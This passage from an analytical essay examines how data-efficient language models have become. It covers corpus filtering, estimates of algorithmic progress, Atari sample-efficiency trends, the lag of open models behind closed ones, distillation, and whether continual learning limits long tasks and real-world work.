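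The experiment left out text written by experts or by other models. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the savings from better selection are limited by the number of good pages in the archive.

### Filtering as research

Patel has often argued that AI progress depends on human expertise in the form of data, and his result could seem to support this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to that reading in August, before the results were out. On Patel's podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel, 2026), he distinguished paying experts to write or label examples from working out which existing text is worth training on.

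Greenblatt believes that very little of the improvement in pretraining text came from expert labour. He attributes most of it to research into which datasets work and to tedious work on filters. He thinks the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered corpus, is better described as an algorithmic improvement "that you can study with some GPUs". An automated researcher could filter a corpus in two ways, train a small model on each version, keep the better filter and repeat. He accepts that the internet also has more text now, but expects this to have mattered much less.

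Patel agreed during the conversation that this work resembles automated engineering. When he published the results, he added that progress on data might speed up considerably once AI systems can run such experiments themselves. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call "data".

Greenblatt's classification seems right for forecasting how fast AI will improve, because filtering is work that researchers do and machines might take over. But when the question is whether models learn more from each example, filtering should count as better data, because the learner has not changed. Filtering also requires having more data than the model needs. A laboratory can discard nine pages in ten and still have trillions of tokens, but the wholesaler's model needs nearly everything the accountant writes.

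In these corpora, people and separate classifiers selected the examples before training began. If the model had chosen its own examples, the selection would count as better learning, because it would be part of how the model learns.

Greenblatt also proposed a comparison for the training that follows pretraining. A strong current model would build one training pipeline with today's methods and very few human experts, and another with 2024 methods and many experts. He expected today's methods to do quite well without many experts, but he had no results. Because the two pipelines differ in both methods and number of experts, separating the two effects would also require testing the old methods with few experts and the new methods with many.

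### What the published rates hold fixed

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each one predicted the same Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of English text called Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which both error terms shrink every year:

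L = A/N^α × e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rate r describes improvement in the use of weights, and s describes improvement in the use of data. The formula omits the constant E because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably. In the fitted formula, the computation needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people often round to 3.

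The formula appears to give a separate rate for data efficiency. The number of tokens needed halves every (β/s) × ln 2 years. With the fitted values of 0.040 for β and 0.036 for s, the halving time is about nine months. The same calculation for model size gives almost 12 years. If these figures are taken at face value, nearly all the progress was in data efficiency.

However, the 95% interval for s runs from just below zero to 0.080, so the results are compatible with no improvement in the use of data. Raising s and lowering r, or the reverse, also has little effect on the fit's predictions, which is why only the combined rate is statistically significant. Even with a precise value of s, the method could not distinguish better text from better use of the same text. For image recognition, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar method and found that most of the progress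 saved computation rather than data.

At their rate, algorithms would have improved by a factor of about 22,000 over nine years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for that gain in experiments with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 that multiplying their individual gains would have given.

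Most of the missing gain appeared only in extrapolations to larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from a factor of about 8 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower level. Researchers could therefore switch designs once, keep buying more chips and seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything else. Much of that progress would disappear if it were measured against an early transformer instead of an LSTM.

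Drawing on other papers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection contributed a factor of 3 or less, which they call highly uncertain. Patel's factor of 12 does not necessarily conflict with this because, as Byrnes points out, better training text only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed text but can raise benchmark scores much more.

A newer estimate uses benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 of them into a single scale of capability, and related it to F, the computation used for training:

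capability = k × log F + q

Here k is how much capability extra computation buys, and q is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

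e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

The result depends heavily on which Llama generation sets k. The first gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The corpus is not held fixed from one developer's model to the next, so both better text and better learning raise q.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, thinks the usual rates of progress greatly overstate how much the core learning method has improved. He estimates that changes to that method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

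He checked this against nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggested how the 600-fold drop might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (faster code) × 5 (learning methods) × 8 (better data) = 600

A factor of 5 over seven years is about 26% a year, close to the 24% that Patel's grid gave for recipes. The agreement is weak support, because Byrnes guessed the factors to see whether his view was plausible. A run of nanochat costs less than a restaurant dinner for two, though, so someone could easily train it on OpenWebText and measure how much the data contributed.

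| Estimate | Computation saved per year | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 times | Quality of prediction on the same texts | Recipe and corpus |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Capability across benchmarks | Recipe and corpus |
| Byrnes on nanochat, learning methods | 1.26 times (guess) | Test score | Recipe and corpus, with the credit divided by guesswork |
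| Patel's grid, recipes | 1.24 times | Test score and corpus | Recipe |
| Patel's grid, corpora | 1.51 times | Test score and recipe | Corpus |

Every rate in the table counts computation, so none of them measures how quickly models are becoming more data-efficient.

### Learning curves from games

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured data efficiency directly for reinforcement learning programs. Dorner used learning curves from published papers to find how many frames of play each program needed to reach a fixed score. Old and new programs play the same Atari games, so researchers can't improve the results by cleaning up the training data. A newer program may get more useful data by exploring the game better, but exploration is part of how it learns.

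On 57 Atari games, the number of frames needed to match DQN, a program from 2015, halved about every 11 months. With other programs as the standard, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, it was 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues summarise these results as a halving time of 5 to 18 months.

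Over the same period, the most ambitious Atari projects increased the frames they used per game from 200 million to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of play to almost 48 years. Their data use doubled every seven months, faster than data efficiency on these games improved. So the growth of language-model corpora does not show that data efficiency has not improved. Developers may have trained better learners on more text because they wanted more capable models.

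Part of the progress came from attention to the problem rather than from new ideas. Researchers retuned Rainbow, a program from 2017, to update its network more often per frame. It then needed less than a tenth as much play on a smaller set of games, but used up to 32 times as much computation per frame. Developers of language models had little reason to use more computation to save data while text was plentiful, so their slow past progress is a poor guide to what they could achieve if they tried.

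Dorner's data end in 2020, but EfficientZero V2 allows a rough update. In 2024 it beat the human baseline on the median game after two hours of play, or about 400,000 frames. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game and still ended below that baseline. The number of frames needed therefore fell at least 500-fold in nine years, halving about once a year, in line with the earlier trend. The newer test uses only some of the 57 games, so the match may be partly luck.

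Dorner warned against extending the trends far. One trend implied that a simulated walker would learn to walk reasonably well from a single frame of experience within six and a half years. He also relied on other people's learning curves, often from programs designers had tuned for the highest final score rather than for fast learning.

### A series from open models

Anyone could build a similar series for language models whose developers publish the weights, the model's size and the number of training tokens. They would give every model the same test, choose a fixed score, and record each year the fewest training tokens used by any model released so far that reached it. If that number fell from 4 trillion to 2 trillion and then to 1 trillion in successive years, data efficiency would appear to be doubling annually.

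Larger models could produce such a fall without any improvement in learning. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 100 billion weights would match the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 after about 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 5.5 trillion. The opposite error is also likely, because developers now tend to train small models on extra text, which raises the token count even if learning has improved. The series should therefore compare models of similar size, or at least adjust for size.

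Published totals also reflect how much data a developer chose to use, which may be far more than the model needed. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens might have passed the chosen level after 3 trillion. Where developers release intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo, a tester can look for when the model first reached that level.

Text written by other models distorts token counts more. A small model may need few tokens because a larger one wrote them, and the count leaves out the text the larger model was trained on. For a similar reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models that had learned from a larger model in this way. Differences between tokenizers matter less, and a tester can avoid them by using character counts, if the developer reports them.

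The result also depends on the chosen level of skill. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried a simple series of this kind for computation, the amount needed to match one older model halved every 15 months, while the amount needed to match another halved every 6 months. A careful series would report several skill levels and use questions written after all the models' training data was collected, so that no model could have seen the answers. It would still lag behind the leading commercial models, because their makers do not publish token counts.

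Even with all these adjustments, each new model usually combines a new recipe with a new corpus. When the record falls sharply, finding out which was responsible still requires training the new recipe on an older corpus. Patel's grid suggests that a small version of this test is affordable if the developer has published the recipe.

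## Looking for progress that laboratories have not announced

Models can come to need much less data without anyone intending it. The clearest precedent is in-context learning, which came from training models to predict text.

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically put 10 to 100 examples in GPT-3's context window without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 71.2% right, better than any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. It did poorly on some other tasks, such as judging whether two sentences use a word in the same way.

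The researchers were looking for this ability. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of it, scoring only 4% on another set of questions, and they built GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to test whether the ability would grow with size. But they still trained the model to predict the next token, not to learn from examples in its context.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) later traced in-context learning to features of the training data. It emerged when items came in clusters and many kinds of item were rare, and it was stronger when an item's meaning could change. Ordinary language has all these features. Transformers trained on such data learned in context, but recurrent networks, an older design, did not.

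The gain was also easy to miss, because anyone who tracked only training tokens would have seen no improvement, even as the examples needed for some new tasks fell from thousands to dozens. Brown and colleagues listed poor data efficiency in pretraining among GPT-3's limitations, since it was still trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. They also could not tell how often the model was learning a new task and how often it was recognising one from its training.

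OpenAI published all this, so it is a precedent for an unplanned gain but not for a secret one. There is some evidence that companies also have advantages they do not share. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using this formula:

Y = β₀ + β × log(c) + δ + ν + ε

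Y is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, and c is the training computation. δ depends on the release period and ν on the developer, while ε covers everything else about the model. Developer-specific effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others to reach the same score.

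These figures show that some companies are unusually efficient, but not why. The company effect includes better learning methods, but also good datasets and text from larger "teacher" models. The computation used to train a teacher does not count towards c.

### Seven places to look

If a laboratory found a way to add a skill to a model's weights with a tenth of the data it used to need, it might not announce it, but the change could affect its hiring, its products and its customer terms. Benchmarks that measure learning give more direct evidence, but only about models that outsiders can test.

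| Sign | If data needs had fallen tenfold | What it looks like now | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data per new skill | Tens of experts instead of hundreds | At least hundreds, according to Patel | Other models write the examples |
| How quickly rivals catch up | A longer lag, unless rivals copy the results | Roughly four to eight months | Changes in computing power, staff moves or copying |
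| Weights that differ by customer | Private updates from one firm's corrections | Patel says no online system yet learns different things for different users | Cheaper add-ons, with no better learning |
| Terms on customer data | Permission to update a customer's own copy | Cursor trains a shared model on accepted edits | A need for more data of any kind |
| Frequency of updates | Possibly daily changes, if online learning also works | A new OpenAI version about every seven weeks | More chips or faster testing |
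| New programming languages | The same skill from a tenth as much code | Patel says models need many experts, but cites no test | Practice programs written by models |
| System cards and job advertisements | Repeated safety tests, and staff to manage customers' weights | Makers of leading models do not publish token counts | New rules, or research that has not worked yet |

Purchases of expert data bear most directly on whether laboratories have become more data-efficient, if measured by the number of experts per skill rather than total spending. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit people to produce training data. The listings ask for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. If each skill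 took hundreds of experts in mid-2026, the laboratories buying this data were probably not yet relying on a method ten times more data-efficient, though one of them could have been testing such a method.

A fall in hiring would be harder to interpret, because a laboratory could replace some experts with AI while its models still needed as many examples as before. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that Zyphra and Chinese laboratories prefer examples from other models because they are much cheaper than examples from people. According to *Rethinking the Data Moat*, an investor's blog post, Greenblatt thinks laboratories improved their reinforcement-learning environments largely with AI labour.

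Release dates are easier to check. A table of models from Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists five successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, or one every 52 days on average. More frequent releases could mean that models need less data, but a company with more chips can also train more often. A better check is to ask a model every day about the past week's events, with search and memory turned off. Consistently correct answers would suggest that its weights were changing between releases, unless the company was adding the news to the model's context.

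Anyone who can fine-tune a model could test Patel's claim about new programming languages by inventing a small language that no training corpus could contain. They would train older and newer models on increasing numbers of example programs and record how many each model needed to pass 80% of a set of tests. A drop from 5,000 programs to 500 would be a tenfold gain in data efficiency, at least for that kind of language.

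Real programming languages released after a model's training data ends are a weaker test than invented ones. By the time the next model comes out, its developer may have had other models write millions of practice programs in the new language and checked them by running them. Even an invented language may resemble an older one, which raises the same question as GPT-3 did about whether a model is learning something new or recognizing something it saw in training.

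A company will want to train on its customers' work whether its models need a lot of data or can now learn from very little, so a contract term that allows such training is ambiguous evidence of progress. The wholesaler should look for a narrower clause that lets the provider update a private copy of the weights and specifies who can delete it or restore an earlier version. Even then, the wholesaler would need to test whether the weights had changed.

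A *system card* is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. In the card for a model that keeps learning, the developer should explain which version it tested and how often it repeats the tests. Job advertisements for researchers in continual learning show only that a company is working on the problem. Advertisements for engineers to store, restore and bill for thousands of customers' weights would be stronger evidence, because a company has less reason to hire them before it has a working product. It helps to save copies of cards, advertisements and contracts now and compare them with later versions.

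### What the four-month lag can show

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Patel takes this as evidence that data drives progress. Rivals can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they cannot see its training settings or design details. He argues that catching up would be harder if those settings and details drove progress.

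The lag may be longer than four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the results. An open model could therefore count as having caught up even with a lower score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Requiring the open model to have a higher estimated score raises the average lag to six months.

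Open models also tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though this may be partly because outside companies serve the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Even a gap of eight months is short, so the inference does not depend on the exact figure.

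Large-scale copying seems to happen. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens this way. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens.

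Lambert thinks this much text could improve a model meaningfully, but he doubts it was crucial. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* similarly describes copied answers as mostly a starting point, with the large gains coming afterwards from reinforcement learning. If so, a rival cannot get the most important part of the training through a public interface. In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that strong open models can now serve as teachers too, so copying does not require access to a closed model.

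Methods also spread faster than Patel assumes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computation. Methods also spread when researchers gossip and change employers. These cases show that the lag can be short even when the advance is a method, but they concern major advances, and rivals may find it harder to copy many small adjustments.

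Another possible explanation is that rivals catch up mainly because they keep buying more chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. This contradicts Patel less directly than it seems to, because the study calculates computation from the number of weights and training tokens. A laboratory that trains on ten times as much text therefore appears to have used ten times as much computation.

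A rough calculation shows how these explanations could combine. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, as Epoch AI says of many open-model companies. If computation grows fourfold a year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or 20 months

The rival also benefits from advances made in the meantime. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such advances reduce the computation needed by a factor of 2.7 a year. If so, the two rates combine to a factor of 10.8 a year, and the lag falls to just under 12 months. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that copying outputs narrows the computing gap "several times". If it narrows the gap from a factor of 10 to 3.3, the lag falls to about six months.

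The close match with the stricter estimate is partly luck, because a factor of two or five would also fit Epoch's guess. But copying halves the lag in this example without being the main cause of progress, so a reader can accept that copying matters and still reject Patel's inference.

The lag is even less useful for detecting a secret advance. If Anthropic found a way to train Claude with a tenth of the data, Claude's answers might improve, but a rival could copy them without knowing the method, so the lag could stay the same.

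Patel may still be right that data drives progress. His experiment with Han in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is much better evidence for this than the lag is, at least for pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some leading laboratory has cut its data needs tenfold, and then sees a sharp fall in the number of experts hired per skill. The reader judges that such a fall would happen 60% of the time if the advance were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the fall is three times as likely if the advance is real.

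In 100 such situations, 10 would involve a real advance, and 6 of those would show the sign. Of the other 90, 18 would show it too. The chance that the advance is real is therefore 6 out of 24, or 25%. The same calculation in odds is

(10/90) × (60/20) = 1/3

which is one chance in favour for every three against.

The result depends on how likely the reader thinks the other explanations are. If cheap examples from other models had a 50% chance of causing the fall without real progress, the fall is only 1.2 times as likely with real progress as without it, and the estimate rises from 10% to 12%.

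Suppose a fall in hiring has raised the estimated probability of a real advance to 25%. A second, unrelated sign that was also three times as likely with a real advance as without one would raise the estimate to 50%. Lower sales at companies that sell expert data might add much less, because both signs could result from laboratories switching to examples from models. Once hiring has fallen, lower sales might be 90% likely with a real advance and 85% likely without one, which would raise the estimate only from 25% to 26%. Similarly, a contract clause about private weights and a job advertisement for someone to manage them may both come from the same product launch. An outsider's test with an invented programming language would add more, because it does not depend on the company's plans.

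Silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A laboratory with an advance has good reason to hide it from rivals, and might not notice it if it came from a change made for another purpose. Suppose we initially estimate a 10% chance that a laboratory has made such an advance. If 70% of laboratories with one would say nothing for six months, and all laboratories without one would also say nothing, six months of silence lowers the estimate only to about 7%. Longer silence is stronger evidence, since staff change jobs and customers notice what a product can do. If only 20% could keep the advance quiet for three years, silence for that long would lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%.

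## Which work the two limits hold back

Whether low data efficiency and fixed weights matter depends on the work. An accountant's calculator, for example, doesn't need to improve with use. People have argued about this since June 2025, when Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that models make poor employees because they do not improve with feedback.

### An assistant on its first day

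Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with language models, to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit a language model. A new human editor might start no better, but his editors had become extremely good by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about how to work better. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions.

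The models did improve within a session, but they lost what they had learned by the next one. When he drafted an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, but they became useful after he rewrote those paragraphs himself. Summaries also lost information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

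Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further AI progress, companies could automate such work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him that the problem was important.

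Lambert, in *Interconnects*, replied in August 2025 that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that the tools disappointed because nobody gives a model the information an employee has. All the writing in his newsletter comes to about 500,000 tokens, by one model's estimate, and would fit in an existing context window, but even he had never tried putting it in one. He expected better ways of managing such material in 2026, and in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He thought more context and computing power would be enough to achieve this, and that the result need not resemble human learning.

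The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar reply. If a model can pick up Patel's style from four rewritten paragraphs, Patel could save a set of such examples and load them at the start of every session. A programmer could write the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code, where the model would see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz also pointed out that some employees bring in no profit for years, and that hardly any firm has put as much effort into preparing a model for one job as firms put into training those employees.

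These replies are convincing for anything that someone can write down or show by example. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, learning in context raised scores more than updating the weights did. But when the best system tested by Asawa and colleagues kept everything in context, it achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, so more context had not solved the problem for early-2026 models. Lambert himself accepts that harder work, such as new biological research, requires behaviour that models have to learn from scratch in training.

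### Paying for training once

Low data efficiency may matter less than it appears from the ratios, because a lab pays for training once and uses the result many times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel attributes this view to people who think more training will be enough. A model that needs a million times more data than a person is still good value if its training cost is spread over billions of sessions.

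Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million teaching a model one skill, including the experts, the practice environments and the computation. That comes to 10 cents a use if the skill is used 100 million times, but $10,000 a use if it is used only 1,000 times.

If F is the cost of training, n is the number of uses and c is the cost of running the model once, then

cost per use = F/n + c

If a person charges w for the same task, training the model pays off when

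n > F/(w − c)

If a person costs $20 per use and the model costs $1 to run, the skill has to be used about 526,000 times to recover the training cost. Ordinary invoicing is done far more often than that. For a skill that one firm needs 1,000 times, training would have to cost less than $19,000, about 1/500 of the cost in the example. Higher data efficiency would lower the training cost F, though probably not in proportion, since some costs do not depend on the amount of data.

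Patel gives a real example of work where a trained model would have few uses. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that her job involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn the task. Patel thinks this misses the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way. Somebody would have to build one training process for this laboratory's macrophages and another for its next small task, while a human assistant learns each task from a few remarks.

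Two developments would weaken this argument. A model that could set up its own training might make F very small. Or practice on thousands of common tasks might make models good enough at learning in context to pick up rare ones within a session, and n would then count almost every use of the model. The laboratories are betting on the second, which Patel calls an open empirical question.

### Four kinds of work

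How common a task is matters because of the cost argument. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts, so it matters whether a program or person can check the result, and whether a model can attempt the task thousands of times in a copy of the task environment that can be reset.

| Work | How common | Checking the result | Thousands of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Very common | Usually quick, by running tests | Yes, in identical copies |
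| Computer use | Very common | Usually quick | Only in copies of the software |
| Robotics | Common in homes, often unusual elsewhere | Often quick | Only in simulation |
| Running a business | Every business differs | Takes months or years | No |

Coding does well on all three counts. It also suits a model with fixed weights because much of what an experienced colleague knows is already written in the code, which the model can reread in each new session. The limits still matter for what the code leaves out, such as why the team rejected a simpler design, but Mowshowitz's comments would cover some of that.

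Computer use means operating ordinary software and websites through the screen. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 a model would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He expected slow progress because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded, there was no large body of recorded computer use to train on, and even simple ideas had taken laboratories years to get working. Mowshowitz would have bet on an earlier date, arguing that a tax return breaks down into small, repetitive steps that are easy to check.

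Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, puts more emphasis on the difficulty of repetition. Anyone can check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build copies of such sites, but this will take a lot of labour until models can do it. Low data efficiency therefore seems to delay computer use without preventing it, at least for software that many firms use.

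In robotics the delay is likely to be longer. Patel points out that people need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. The hardware is evidently good enough, so he blames the learning algorithm. Because models learn so slowly, companies have to record people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand different homes. The cost argument still applies, since millions of households need these chores done. As with driving, companies will pay for enormous amounts of experience when the market is large enough. Better data efficiency would help most with robots that lack such a market, such as one that has to handle a single warehouse's unusual stock.

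Running a business is the hardest of the four. A decision about prices may take a year to show results, and nobody can replay the year with different prices and compare. Patel says the same of winning court cases and elections. Simulations exist, but they are much simpler than a real firm. In one called Vending-Bench, a model manages a vending machine. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Their failures had more to do with staying coherent than with learning. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

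### From one hour to sixteen

If these limits were a general obstacle to long tasks, the length of task that models can complete should have stopped growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this for over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, first measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the curve is

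P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. If β is 1, the chance of completing a four-hour task rose from 20% to at least 80% in little more than a year. Both models' weights stayed fixed during use.

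The exact values are uncertain. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 60-minute estimate predates the correction and the 16-hour estimate follows it, so the mistake is unlikely to have exaggerated the rise. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 16-hour estimate anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models since 2023.

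Increasing a model's time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from one hour to sixteen is outside that easier range.

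This is strong evidence that fixed weights don't prevent models from doing long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a model can become an experienced employee, because METR chose tasks that need no earlier knowledge of a project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so a 16-hour task is about two days' work for someone who has just arrived. A program can also check the tasks' results, which makes them the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

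METR has since looked at other kinds of work in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

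METR's researchers have presumably learned what makes a good test by running many bad ones, so this result fits Patel's argument, but it does not show that a lack of learning caused the failure. METR could check by giving a model staff comments on twenty earlier designs and seeing whether the next design was better.

### Real work in companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models can handle much shorter stretches of it. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

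Slow adoption is an unlikely explanation here, since few companies know these models better or have more reason to use them. But employees may give the models harder tasks as they improve, which would keep the measured success rate low even if the models were getting better quickly. Naam's comparison shows that METR's numbers do not apply to ordinary work, but it does not establish that a lack of online learning is the reason.

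Another reason is that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks only whether it works, as METR found in follow-up work. An employer has to deal with the whole result, including the parts no test covers.

For firms outside the AI industry, Patel's evidence is laboratories' revenue. In December 2025, he argued that it was about four orders of magnitude below what the world's knowledge workers earn, and that it would be far higher if models could do those workers' jobs. He rejects the usual explanation, that new technology spreads slowly, because he thinks a model as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm would already know how good it was.

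Revenue is a rough measure of usefulness, since competition can make a valuable service cheap, and the laboratories have grown quickly since Patel wrote. Firms may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to learning, such as privacy and liability for mistakes. Some of these problems don't apply to Patel's own experience. He wanted the tools to work and had no management to persuade, but he still hired a person to rewrite his transcripts because he could not teach a model his preferences. However, this is only one user's experience with mid-2025 models.

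The founders of Engram also say, in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, that a poor grasp of new and changing contexts holds models back more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Engram is a start-up working on this problem, so its founders have an interest in making that claim.

### Six months in a context window

A longer context window could help with this if it held enough of a job. How long the window has to be depends on what goes into it.

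The accountant's corrections come to 100,000 tokens a month, or 600,000 in six months. Epoch AI estimates that everything a person reads and thinks at work comes to about 100,000 tokens a day as text, which is 12.5 million over 125 working days. A visual record is far larger. At Epoch's assumed rate of two screenshots a second and 250 tokens for each, 1,000 hours of work take

1,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 250 = 1.8 billion tokens

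The last column of the table uses $2.50 per million tokens, the price Lambert lists for long inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025.

| Six months of | Tokens | Cost of reading it once |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's corrections | 600,000 | $1.50 |
| Everything read and thought, as text | 12.5 million | $31 |
| Screenshots, two a second | 1.8 billion | $4,500 |

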